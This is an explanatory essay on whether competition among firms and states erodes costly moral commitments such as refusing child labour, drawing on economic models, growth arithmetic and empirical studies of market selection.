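# Competitive selection against costly moral commitments among firms and states

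## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

A costly moral commitment is a rule or expenditure that a firm or state keeps on moral grounds even though doing so lowers its profit, growth or security. Examples include a manufacturer refusing to employ children, an engineering company turning down a weapons contract, and a government enforcing a ban that its neighbours ignore. Economists and philosophers have long suspected that competition makes such commitments rarer, because rivals without them have more resources to compete with.

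In a hypothetical market, two workshops sell identical shirts for £10 each. One hires only adults and spends £9.50 making each shirt, while the other also hires children and spends £9. If each sells 100,000 shirts a year, the owner who refuses child labour earns £50,000 and her rival earns £100,000. Both can stay in business at that price, but the rival has twice as much to spend on machines and salesmen. If he cuts his price to £9.25, he still makes 25p a shirt, while she must either match him at a loss of 25p a shirt or lose customers.

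The general argument runs as follows.

1. Keeping a costly moral commitment uses up resources.
2. Resources decide which firms and states survive and how fast they grow.
3. Some rivals do not keep the commitment and so do not bear its cost.
4. Therefore the commitment becomes rarer, or the actors who keep it come to hold a smaller share of the total resources.

The conclusion follows only if nothing offsets the cost. Buyers who pay extra for shirts made by adults would offset it, as would a wealthy owner who covers the losses, a law that binds both workshops, or a steady supply of new founders with the same scruple. Most disagreement about real firms and states is about how strong these offsets are.

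### Exit, slower growth and abandonment

The owner who refuses child labour may go out of business, or she may start hiring children. She may also stay in business for decades while her rival reinvests his larger profit, so that her share of the trade shrinks even though she has never made a loss.

Exit and slower growth are forms of selection, in which the make-up of a population changes because some members grow, shrink or disappear faster than others. Abandonment is adaptation, in which surviving members change their conduct through imitation, pressure or eroded norms. Selection can remove or shrink a committed firm without anyone changing their mind. A count of surviving firms would not show adaptation, because a firm that abandons its commitment still exists. States seldom disappear, so slower growth and abandonment matter more for them than exit does.

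### Survival without intention

The reasoning took its modern form in economics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) wanted a theory of the firm that did not assume managers find and take the most profitable course. Under uncertainty, every course has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap, so nobody can identify the most profitable one in advance, but economists can observe afterwards which firms made a profit. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners intended.

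Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller has learned anything or changed course. Another of his examples is closer to the shirt workshops. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not altered his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower relative costs, so more of them survive and the average firm still becomes less labour-intensive. Similarly, the manager of every surviving firm in an industry could truthfully report that the firm had never lowered its moral standards, even if standards across the industry had fallen steeply.

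Alchian then reintroduced adaptation. Managers who cannot calculate the best course copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he explained conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios this way. A manager who imitates a thriving rival may adopt its labour practices along with its machinery, without knowing which produced the profit. A moral commitment could therefore spread because a lucky firm happened to have it.

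Luck also limits what can be inferred from a single firm's survival or failure. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is level with the loser again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. A firm that has kept an expensive principle for a century may have survived by chance, so its survival does not show that the principle cost it little. Similarly, a principled firm may go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to its principle.

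Milton Friedman used the idea differently in 1953, when he cited natural selection as one ground for assuming that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns. Businesses whose habits happen to match that behaviour prosper and can expand, while others lose resources and last only if somebody supplies more from outside. His argument is easily confused with Alchian's. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early work at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, notes that evolutionary economists praise his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

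Whether a firm can keep a costly moral commitment depends largely on which of the two versions is right. If only firms close to maximum returns can last, any cost eventually puts a firm out of business. Alchian's condition is weaker. A firm needs only positive profits, so it can keep a commitment that leaves it profitable. The two conditions are sometimes said to coincide under perfect competition, but Alchian thought this reply hid a real difference behind "a very implausible assumption".

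### Slack

That difference leaves room for slack, meaning resources an actor can spend on something other than competing without losing its position. How much slack the scrupulous shirt-maker has depends on what counts as her position. If she only needs to stay in business, she has 50p a shirt to spare at a price of £10, even after paying for her scruple. But she may have no slack if she needs to keep her market share, because her rival has twice as much to reinvest.

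Slack also depends on an actor's rivals. Alchian compared survival to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. Firms in an inefficient trade can keep many scruples for a long time, but one efficient entrant can make those scruples unaffordable. When the price of shirts falls to £9.25, the owner loses her slack even though nothing in her own workshop has changed.

### The same logic applied to a vice

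Gary Becker's 1957 book on the economics of discrimination applied this reasoning to prejudiced employers. An employer who dislikes a group of workers will pay to avoid them. Suppose he hires others at £11 an hour for work that the group would do equally well for £10. An employer without the prejudice hires the cheaper workers, undercuts him and grows. The prejudiced employer has to accept a lower return, sell up or change his hiring. Friedman had already suggested, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that discrimination should be worst where monopoly is strongest, and that in a competitive industry it should matter only where other employees object to working with the group or customers object to the product.

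If competition penalises employers who pay more in order to discriminate, as Becker concluded, it also penalises those who pay more out of conscience. Selection acts against the extra cost whatever the motive, and Andrei Shleifer's later model of price competition relies on the same symmetry. Friedman's exceptions also apply to moral commitments. A firm can safely refuse to employ children where customers insist on it, because the refusal then earns back what it costs and is no longer a costly commitment in the sense used here. A firm with monopoly profits can also keep a costly moral commitment, just as it can continue to discriminate.

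### Whether commerce civilises or corrupts

The dispute over what markets do to morals is much older. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), Hirschman surveyed more than two centuries of it and found that the opposing schools had almost entirely ignored each other.

The common opinion in the mid-eighteenth century was that commerce improves people. Montesquieu thought it softened barbarous manners. The most detailed explanation Hirschman could find came from a commercial manual by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704, which said that a merchant has to be wise and honest to succeed, and avoids scandal for fear of damaging his credit. Ricard was in effect denying the premise that morality is a net cost. Writing after the Industrial Revolution, Georg Simmel added that competition makes sellers study their customers' wishes with an attentiveness otherwise found only in love.

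By then the opposite view had become dominant. Marx and Engels described capitalism as corroding love, family and patriotism. Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that a market economy needs truth, trust, restraint and obligation, that it inherited these from religion and earlier social orders, and that the pursuit of individual advantage wears them away. Hirschman named this the self-destruction thesis. Its mechanism is almost entirely adaptation, and in Hirsch's account the values can disappear without anyone going bankrupt. The survey also covers two opposing theses, one that the remnants of feudal society hold capitalism back and the other that they keep it healthy.

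Hirschman thought it overwhelmingly likely that commerce both builds and erodes morals. The moral basis of a market society would then be "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time", with the balance depending on circumstances that would need to be specified. Fourcade and Healy, in *Moral Views of Market Society*, reviewed later work in sociology and economics and found that scholars still held the rival views, both as theories and as moral arguments.

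Replenishment can keep a commitment from vanishing even when selection works against it. Suppose that each year 5 per cent of the firms with a commitment give it up or are replaced by firms without one, while 1 per cent of the firms without it move the other way. If *s* is the committed share, the flows balance when 0.05*s* = 0.01(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The commitment then remains uncommon but persists. Alchian wrote more generally that how common a type of behaviour is depends on both how viable it is and how often somebody tries it.

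The civilising argument applies more narrowly than its proponents supposed. Ricard's merchant is careful with people who might lend to him or buy from him. A child in a workshop does not lend to him, and the buyer of a shirt may never learn who sewed it. Hirschman observes that the violence of early commercial expansion fell mainly on the African, Asian and American societies that Europeans penetrated. This is roughly what one would expect if trade rewards decency only towards people whose goodwill is useful to the trader.

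He also explains why economists who admired markets gave the argument so little attention. Under perfect competition, buyers and sellers are anonymous and take prices as given, so they have nothing to negotiate and form no lasting ties. The civilising effects and slack both arise only when markets depart from that ideal. Firms are therefore least able to keep a costly moral commitment in the same markets where decent dealing earns them the least loyalty.

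### Contests that everyone would like to end, and contests that one side would not

Suppose now that both shirt-makers dislike employing children. While both refuse to do it, shirts cost £9.50 to make and sell for £10. Then one starts employing children to win customers, and the other follows. The cost falls to £9 a shirt, and competition lowers the price to £9.50. Both owners still earn 50p a shirt, but they now employ children, which neither wanted.

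This is a race to the bottom, in which each actor lowers a standard because others have lowered theirs or may do so. It is also negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off, in its own judgment, than an available agreement would. The participants here are the owners. Buyers get a cheaper shirt and would pay for any return to the old standard. Two states that arm against each other when both would rather spend the money at home are in the same position as the owners. They need a way to bind each other, and each has reason to want one.

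If the second owner instead has no objection to child labour, he loses nothing he values when standards fall, and he would give up an advantage by signing a pact. His rival is now at an inherent disadvantage, because her values limit her in a way that his do not limit him. She can pay him to stop, beat him in some other way, or find an authority that will compel him, but she cannot appeal to a shared wish to stop.

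The extreme case is a power-maximiser, an actor that values growth and control for their own sake. Most actors, even selfish ones, eventually want to use their gains for something else, which gives others something to bargain over. This may also let a moral actor keep pace through strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's competitive methods while keeping different final aims, as long as its commitment does not forbid those methods.

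One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the rival would sign an enforceable agreement if offered one. The rival's own statements are poor evidence of this, because a firm that profits from low standards has good reason to call itself a reluctant competitor and risks nothing by doing so until someone proposes enforceable rules.

### Why the answer matters

The stakes are highest for actors that become very rich. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether humanity will deliberately reach a "mostly-great future", one that captures most of the value achievable. This could happen if most people with power came to an accurate view of what is good and wanted to promote whatever is good, so that they would change course if they learned they had been mistaken. Even then, "blockers" could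 stop them, such as an early event that puts the best outcomes permanently out of reach. Forethought doubts that such wide convergence is likely and places more hope in trade and compromise among people who partly agree. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgements that depend heavily on what powerful people will want and be able to do.

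Competitive selection would affect both the willingness and the ability to act on a moral conclusion. If wealth goes mainly to actors that never sacrificed anything for a moral commitment, those most able to act on a moral conclusion will tend to be the least inclined to. An actor with rivals close behind also cannot give away a tenth of its income without losing ground, however sincere it is. An actor with no serious rival does have resources to spare, and the selection argument does not rule out its using them well. But it may no longer want to, having adapted to years of needing to win.

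## How quickly a moral cost becomes a loss of share

The owner who refuses to use child labour earns half as much on each shirt as her rival. She may lose a little of her market share or nearly all of it, depending on how fast profits turn into growth and how long this continues.

### The share equation

In a simple model, a market has two groups of firms that earn the same rate of surplus before spending anything on moral commitments. Uncommitted firms reinvest the whole surplus and grow at a yearly rate *r*. Committed firms spend a fraction *m* of it on their commitment and reinvest the rest, so they grow at *r*(1 − *m*). The growth gap between the two groups is therefore *mr*.

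With continuous compounding, uncommitted resources grow in proportion to exp(*rt*) and committed resources in proportion to exp(*r*(1 − *m*)*t*). Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio *R* of committed to uncommitted resources after *t* years:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × exp(−*mrt*)

The committed share of the total is *R*/(1 + *R*). Suppose committed firms begin with half of all resources, so that *R* is 1. Their share falls to 10 per cent when *R* is 1/9, which takes ln 9/(*mr*) years. If *r* and *m* are both 10 per cent, that is about 220 years.

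| Fraction of surplus spent (*m*) | Years for a 50% share to fall to 10%, if *r* = 10% | Years if *r* = 100% | Share left (from 50%) once rivals have grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,200 | 220 | 48% |
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 33% |
| 50% | 44 | 4.4 | 3% |

Growth of 100 per cent a year, a rate sometimes discussed for economies run by AI systems, shortens the wait tenfold, but rivals must still grow by the same amount. For *m* = 10 per cent, their resources double about 32 times at either growth rate before the committed share reaches a tenth. Doublings are therefore a more useful measure than years. If rivals' resources multiply by *G*, the ratio falls by a factor of *G* to the power *m*. While rivals grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, a 10 per cent cost halves the ratio and a 50 per cent cost cuts it about 32-fold.

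The 220-year figure favours the selection argument because it assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, which no economy has kept up for anything like that long. But *m* is a fraction of surplus, and surplus can be small. Refusing child labour raises the cost of making a shirt from £9 to £9.50, an increase of less than 6 per cent, but it takes half of the £1 surplus. So *m* is 50 per cent, which puts the owner in the bottom row of the table.

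The equation also assumes that the cost grows with the firm. Turning down a single contract that would have enlarged a firm by 10 per cent leaves it about 9 per cent smaller than it could have been, but the gap need not widen afterwards. A promise of £20,000 a year to a local school takes a smaller fraction of surplus as the firm grows. The loss compounds when the cost recurs in proportion to output, as the cost of employing only adults does.

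New adherents can replenish the committed share here too. Suppose a fraction *μ* of uncommitted resources passes each year to owners who take up the commitment. Conversion then adds *μ*(1 − *s*) to the committed share *s* while selection removes *mrs*(1 − *s*), so the share settles at *μ*/(*mr*). If the growth gap *mr* is one percentage point, converting 0.1 per cent of uncommitted resources each year holds the committed share at 10 per cent.

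A firm can also lose share while getting richer. Firms with *m* = 10 per cent grow about 500-fold while their rivals grow a thousandfold. An owner who wants to run a decent workshop, or to pay for a hospital, may be content with that. Her smaller share matters if her goals depend on relative size, as controlling an industry or influencing its rules usually does.

### Contests with a single winner

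In the share equation, a committed side facing a 10 per cent cost always keeps some share. The loser of a war, a patent race or a contest for an exclusive licence can end up with nothing, and then the size of the moral cost is a poor guide to its consequences.

Economists often model such contests with a formula in which a contestant who spends *x* against a rival's *y* wins with probability *x*^*k*/(*x*^*k* + *y*^*k*). The exponent *k* measures how reliably the bigger spender wins. If a scruple leaves one side with 10 per cent less to spend than its rival, that side wins 47 per cent of the time when *k* is 1, 26 per cent when *k* is 10, and about 0.5 per cent when *k* is 50. In a sealed auction, the higher bid always wins, even if the difference is only a penny.

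A decisive contest can also follow a gradual loss. Committed firms that have fallen to half their rivals' resources, as in the thousandfold example with *m* = 10 per cent, would win a contest with *k* = 10 about once in a thousand times. At the start, when the two sides were equal, they would have had an even chance of winning it. The timing of the decisive contest may therefore matter more to a committed actor than the yearly growth gap.

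### Patient investors

Few owners reinvest everything they earn, as this section has so far assumed uncommitted firms do. If the rival shirt-maker spends 30 per cent of his surplus on himself, while his competitor spends 10 per cent of hers on a moral commitment and 10 per cent on herself, she grows faster, provided that they earn the same surplus before these expenses.

Financial economists have worked out a precise version of this effect while studying whether investors with accurate beliefs end up with everyone else's money. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, describes a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. When all investors follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody invests that way, those with the most accurate forecasts may not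 end up richest. Sandroni let investors choose how much to save and showed that, among those who discount the future equally, the accurate forecasters prosper most.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, also let patience vary. They studied complete markets, in which investors can trade a contract on every possible future event. In these markets, an investor's long-run survival depends only on her discount factor and beliefs, and not on her attitude to risk. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's.

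A companion paper by Blume and Easley (2006), *The Market Organism*, combines the two in a survival index:

survival index = log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Here *β* is the discount factor, *p* the true probability of each event and *q* the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler distance, is zero when her beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that her consumption tends to zero.

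Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two assets pays out each year. One investor knows the odds are even and has a discount factor of 0.95, so his index is log 0.95, or −0.051. A second investor has a discount factor of 0.98 but wrongly believes that heads has a 60 per cent chance, which lowers her index by 0.020, to −0.041. Her index is still higher than his, so she ends up with nearly all the wealth despite being less accurate. In the simplest version of the model, where utility is logarithmic, her wealth relative to his grows by about 1.1 per cent a year.

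These models contain no altruists, so applying them to moral spending requires assuming that gifts come out of the same budget as consumption. In the logarithmic version, an investor with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of his wealth each year and reinvests the rest. An altruist with equally accurate beliefs might spend 1 per cent on herself, give away 1 per cent and reinvest 98 per cent. Her wealth relative to his would grow by about 3 per cent a year, which would raise her share of their combined wealth from a tenth to half in about 70 years. She gains on him despite her gifts because she is more patient and spends less on herself.

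A commitment that restricts what she may invest in has a different effect. Suppose that, for moral reasons, she puts 40 per cent of her money into the asset that pays on heads, when the odds justify 50. Her wealth then follows the same path as if she wrongly believed that heads had a 40 per cent chance, and the restriction lowers her index by 0.020 a year. If she refuses the asset altogether, she is ruined the first time heads comes up. The real economy offers many more than two assets, so refusing one seldom ruins an investor.

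Complete markets are a strong assumption, since no workshop owner can insure against every change in fashion or every new machine. Blume and Easley found that their conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete, and that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. An earlier draft of their paper (2002) describes one way this can happen. An investor who is too optimistic about an asset may save so much that the extra saving outweighs her poor choice of investments. Patience may therefore help an altruist survive, but it does not guarantee that she will. The theory also concerns the very long run, and *The Market Organism* allows for survivors whose periods of substantial consumption become negligibly rare.

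### Separating selection from adaptation

A formula that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 can divide a fall in an industry's average commitment into selection and adaptation. In words, the change in the average of a trait equals the part due to members with more of the trait growing faster or slower, plus the average change within members, weighted by how much each has grown. In symbols:

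Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For firms, *z* is the fraction of surplus each one spends on a commitment, and *w* is the factor by which its resources grow over the period. Cov, the covariance, is negative when firms with a higher *z* grow less. E and the bars denote averages weighted by starting resources. The first term measures selection, and the second measures adaptation.

In a hypothetical industry of two equal-sized mills, one spends 20 per cent of its surplus on safety beyond what the law requires and the other spends nothing, so average commitment is 10 per cent. Over a decade the uncommitted mill doubles in size while the committed mill grows by a factor of 1.8. The committed mill's owner, worried by the comparison, then cuts her safety spending to 15 per cent of surplus. Weighted by the mills' new sizes, average commitment is now 7.1 per cent, a fall of 2.9 percentage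 points. Selection, through the committed mill's smaller share, accounts for 0.5 of those points, and adaptation, through the owner's cut, accounts for 2.4.

If she had kept her spending at 20 per cent, the average would have fallen only to 9.5 per cent, even though her rival had doubled in size. A single decision to cut standards can therefore lower the average more than a decade of unequal growth. But she made that decision because of the growth gap, so a small selection term does not show that competition had little influence.

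The Price equation is an identity that holds for any data, so it does not identify causes. Committed firms might grow slowly because they are old or badly managed, and the selection term would still be negative. The equation also needs an extra term when new firms enter. Researchers who have data on each firm's commitment and growth can use it to tell which kind of change happened.

### How strongly markets select among real firms

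Economists have few such data on moral commitments but a great deal on productivity, which selection should reward much as it penalises a moral cost. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) studied about 36,000 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between firms, a division very close to Price's.

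Shifts between firms contributed little. The median contribution across industries was 10 per cent in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany, where employment in many industries moved towards less productive firms. The contribution varied a lot by industry. In textiles it was 57 per cent in France and negative in the other three countries. These figures describe only selection among firms that stayed in business, because entry and exit could not be measured properly.

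Employment is an imperfect measure of success, so they also tested how well productivity predicted sales growth. It accounted for 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in the typical industry, depending on the country. Almost all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity rather than from its level relative to the industry.

In the typical industry, a 1 per cent rise in current productivity went with sales growth about 0.2 percentage points higher, while a 1 per cent higher level in the previous year went with growth about 0.2 points lower. On those figures, a firm whose productivity fell by 10 per cent and stayed there would lose about 2 per cent of its sales in the first year and then grow normally. A moral cost that worked the same way would make the firm slightly smaller once, whereas the share equation assumes that a standing disadvantage slows growth every year.

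This evidence should be treated with some caution. The main measure of productivity was value added per employee, which higher wages leave unchanged, so it would miss much of the cost of refusing child labour. Profit would reflect that cost. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier study of Italian and French industrial firms, also examined profitability and found that its link with growth was weak too, if it existed at all. Efficient firms in that study mainly earned persistently higher profits, which their owners evidently did not turn into growth at anything like the rate the share equation assumes.

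Broad industry categories may also make selection look weaker than it is. Dosi and colleagues suggest that Fiat, Audi and Ferrari belong to the same industry but do not compete for the same buyers, so differences in their productivity do little to predict which of them will grow. Competition within each segment could be much stronger. They also found signs that selection is stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees, especially in Britain and the United States.

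Syverson's survey of the field, *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive, a finding that is robust across countries, periods and industries. Most of the underlying studies infer output from revenue, which mixes a firm's efficiency with the price it can charge. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Technically efficient producers tended to charge less, so revenue figures had understated their advantage. Efficiency and demand each affected survival more than earlier work had suggested. A producer with high costs can therefore survive if demand for its product is strong enough, but those costs threaten its survival more than revenue figures would imply.

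Even so, *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that productivity and profitability together accounted for little of the variation in exit rates among new American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability had no significant effect.

Luck, or at least whatever these studies leave unmeasured, has a large effect on growth compared with a typical moral cost. In the four-country study, firms' yearly growth rates had a standard deviation of around 20 per cent in France and 40 per cent in Britain. If yearly shocks were independent, a growth gap of one percentage point between two firms would take about 800 years, at the French figure, to add up to the spread that chance produces between them. Between two groups of 100 firms each, it would take about eight years, because individual luck largely averages out. Selection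 can therefore change the make-up of an industry within a decade even though no owner could detect the effect on her own firm.

### Room for moral spending

If inefficient firms can survive in a market, firms with a moral cost of similar size should be able to survive too. Considerable inefficiency does survive. Syverson compared plants within each of several hundred narrowly defined American manufacturing industries and found that, on average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was more than five to one.

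Refusing child labour raised the cost of a shirt by less than 6 per cent. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a cost increase of that size would move the median plant in a typical American industry down to about the 42nd percentile of productivity. A plant at the 90th percentile would still match the median plant if its unit costs rose by nearly 40 per cent.

Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed management practices in 32,000 American plants and found large differences, 40 per cent of which were between plants within the same firm. Many companies therefore keep a badly run plant open alongside a well run one. A firm that can survive the cost of a badly run plant can probably also survive the cost of some moral commitments, especially if it is otherwise well managed.

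This comparison probably overstates the room firms have to bear a moral cost, because productivity gaps partly close over time, whereas a moral cost lasts as long as the commitment does. Syverson reports that between 60 and 80 per cent of a plant's productivity advantage or disadvantage carries over from one year to the next. If that rate holds every year, only 8 to 33 per cent is left after five years. Some of the plants at the bottom of the ranking are therefore only having a bad year.

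The other reason is that unproductive plants often survive because something protects them, such as loyal customers, a remote location or an owner who accepts a low return. A principled firm with the same protection could survive with equally high costs. The two shirt workshops have no such protection, because they sell identical shirts to the same buyers. In an industry with wide productivity gaps and differentiated products, a firm can probably devote several per cent of its spending to a moral commitment for decades. Where products are interchangeable and margins are thin, the same spending may use up all of the firm's profit.

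## Price competition and who pays for a scruple

In the share equation, an owner spends a fixed fraction of surplus on a moral commitment. But owners can change that fraction, and a price war that cuts an owner's income may make her less willing to pay for a commitment she could still afford.

### Willingness to pay falls with the price

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that owners value ethical conduct but treats it as a normal good, which people buy more of when their incomes rise and less of when their incomes fall.

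His first example is child labour. One firm hires children because they cost less than adults, even after allowing for any difference in output, and uses the saving to cut its price. This lowers the market price and the incomes of owners who still employ only adults. As their incomes fall, these owners become less willing to give up money to avoid hiring children, and some start hiring them too. In the most competitive markets, those who refuse go out of business.

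Employing only adults adds 50p to the cost of each shirt, or £50,000 a year for a shirt maker that produces 100,000. Suppose the owner will give up at most 60 per cent of what she could earn by hiring children, and that she sells all 100,000 shirts at the market price, whatever it is.

| Market price | Income if she hires children | Income if she hires only adults | Share of income the scruple costs |
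|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | £100,000 | £50,000 | 50% |
| £9.85 | £85,000 | £35,000 | 59% |
| £9.75 | £75,000 | £25,000 | 67% |
| £9.50 | £50,000 | £0 | 100% |

The employer refuses to hire children when the price is £9.85 but hires them when it falls to £9.75, even though she could still earn £25,000 a year without them. Refusing costs her £50,000 a year at either price, and she has not become greedier. She gives up the scruple well before the price reaches £9.50, below which she would make a loss without child labour.

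Shleifer applies similar reasoning to corruption, executive pay, earnings manipulation and the commercial activities of universities. Corruption shows that competition most threatens the scruples that raise a firm's costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff lowers his costs, so his competitors have to bribe as well or lose business. If the officer instead demands a bribe on top of the tariff, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to report it. Price competition therefore spreads the first kind of bribe much more readily than the second.

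Campaigners can persuade some firms to behave better, and Shleifer expects them to have the most success with firms that can afford the extra cost. Nike can afford it because of its brand, so protests can discourage it from using child labour. A subcontractor with no brand cannot wait for public opinion to change, because most shoppers want cheaper shoes now and do not care who makes them. Shleifer does not claim that refusing child labour always helps the child, since for many poor families the alternative is malnutrition.

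He still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run. Competition drives innovation and growth, and people in richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both individually and through government enforcement. He also argues that people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer.

Growth can help the owner in the table indirectly, if richer customers pay more for her shirts or richer voters pay for factory inspectors, but competition can keep her margin thin however rich the country becomes. At 2 per cent annual growth, incomes take about 35 years to double, while a price war can change an owner's mind within a season. Shleifer himself doubts that firms can survive until public opinion rewards them, and the same doubt applies to firms waiting for growth.

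### When the intensity of competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a different conclusion from a model in which suppliers also care about both money and morals. Each supplier chooses a price *p* and a level of moral conduct *a* to maximise

*V* = [*p* − *c*(*a*)]*D* + *αE*

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of making one unit, *D* is the number of units sold, and *E* is the moral impact of the whole industry's output. The weight *α* measures how much the supplier cares about that impact relative to profit. When prices can adjust freely, the supplier's best choice of *a* satisfies

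*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

The left side is the value the supplier places on the moral benefit, per unit sold, of behaving slightly better. The right side contains the extra production cost and *φ*′, the amount, in money terms, by which better conduct makes the product less attractive to buyers. If buyers prefer better conduct, *φ*′ is negative. Neither side depends on the number of competitors or on how readily customers switch between them, so stronger competition does not change conduct. A cartel would behave no better or worse than competing firms, although it would charge more.

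Suppose the shirt-maker values avoiding child labour at 60p a shirt. At a price of £10, hiring children gives her £1 profit a shirt, while hiring adults gives her 50p profit plus the 60p of moral value, or £1.10. At £9.60, hiring children is worth 60p to her and hiring adults 70p. Hiring adults is better by 10p at either price, so a lower price gives her no reason to switch to hiring children.

The result also applies to misconduct that customers want, such as a doctor issuing undeserved sick notes. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients and lax certification is worth £1 a year to each. When competition is weak, lax certification might attract 50 more patients, each bringing in £20 of profit. When competition is strong, it might attract 200, but lower fees reduce the profit on each to £5. The doctor gains £1,000 either way. Stronger competition means that misconduct attracts more customers,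 but it also makes each customer less profitable, and in the model these effects cancel exactly.

Dewatripont and Tirole identify three assumptions behind this result.

- **Moral concern grows with quantity.** The owner regards 2,000 shirts made by children as twice as bad as 1,000.
- **Prices are flexible.** If an insurer fixed fees so that each patient still brought in £20, strong competition would raise the doctor's gain from laxity to £4,000. When customers prefer decent conduct, fixed prices have the opposite effect, and more competition improves behaviour.
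- **Costs also grow with quantity.** Behaving better adds the same amount to the cost of every unit, however many units the firm makes.

The first assumption excludes many ordinary scruples. An owner may object to employing any children, whether five or fifty, and be willing to pay up to £50,000 a year to avoid it. If her rule against it costs 50p a shirt, she can keep it while she sells up to 100,000 shirts a year, but not at 120,000, when it costs £60,000. Competition therefore makes an owner like her more likely to drop the rule if it makes the surviving firms larger, and less likely if it divides the market among more firms.

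Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because an owner in their model always puts the same money value on a given moral benefit, while an owner in Shleifer's becomes less willing to pay for it as her income falls. Shleifer's assumption probably fits a family that depends on one workshop for its whole income. The fixed value is more plausible for a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies, whose income hardly changes when one of them earns less.

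### Why the most scrupulous may need protection

At £9.40 a shirt, the owner who values her scruple at 60p would still rather employ adults, but she would lose 10p on every shirt. Unless a backer covers the loss, she has to change her conduct or close. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore add the requirement that every supplier cover its costs, which stops the most ethical suppliers from lowering their prices further.

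When suppliers differ in their scruples and competition becomes very intense, all of them converge on the conduct of the least scrupulous for-profit firm. This includes not-for-profits, because they too must break even. A single for-profit firm entering a market served entirely by not-for-profits can therefore bring every supplier down to its standard.

Dewatripont and Tirole find some support for this in a 2005 study of American hospitals by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock. They read it as showing that competition from for-profit hospitals led not-for-profit ones to give more weight to financial results when paying and replacing managers. Donors apparently noticed and gave less. This suggests that the hospitals' priorities changed but does not establish that patients received worse care.

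In the model, ethical suppliers do not always lose customers. When most of its rivals are unscrupulous, an ethical supplier has a moral reason to undercut them, since each customer it wins is one they no longer serve. If it can still cover its costs, it may end up with a larger market share than they have.

Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that not-for-profits must be protected from intense for-profit competition for their status to make any difference. For other markets, they recommend changing company boards, legal forms and disclosure rules instead of weakening competition. They also do not accept their replacement effect, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, as a general argument against markets.

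### When buyers cover the cost

In this model, no matter how intense competition becomes, it removes only the part of a commitment that owners pay for. Buyers may help fund the rest by paying more for a decent product, employees by accepting lower wages from a decent firm, and investors by accepting lower returns.

Suppose a shirt costs 50p more to make with adult labour than with child labour. Buyers will pay 20p more for it, employees give up 10p, investors give up 5p and the owner contributes the remaining 15p. If competition from a rival who contributes nothing forces the owner to stop contributing, only 35p remains and the commitment fails. If buyers would pay 40p more, the buyers, employees and investors would cover 55p without the owner's help, and even a rival with no scruples would earn more by hiring adults.

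Surveys are an unreliable guide to how much extra buyers will pay for ethical goods. The Fair Trade scheme guarantees certified farmers a minimum price and a premium, and it forbids forced and child labour. In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than 75 per cent said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. Yet Americans spent less than $5 per person on all Fair Trade goods in 2011.

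In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) tested how Fair Trade labels affect what shoppers actually buy. They ran their experiments in 26 stores of a New England grocery chain during 2008 and 2009, using the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees sold from bulk bins. In the first experiment, the bins carried either a Fair Trade label or a similar label that showed only the brand. The researchers matched the stores in pairs and randomly chose which store in each pair would start with the Fair Trade label. After four weeks, every store switched to the other label. The coffee stayed the same, so any difference in sales came from telling shoppers about the certification.

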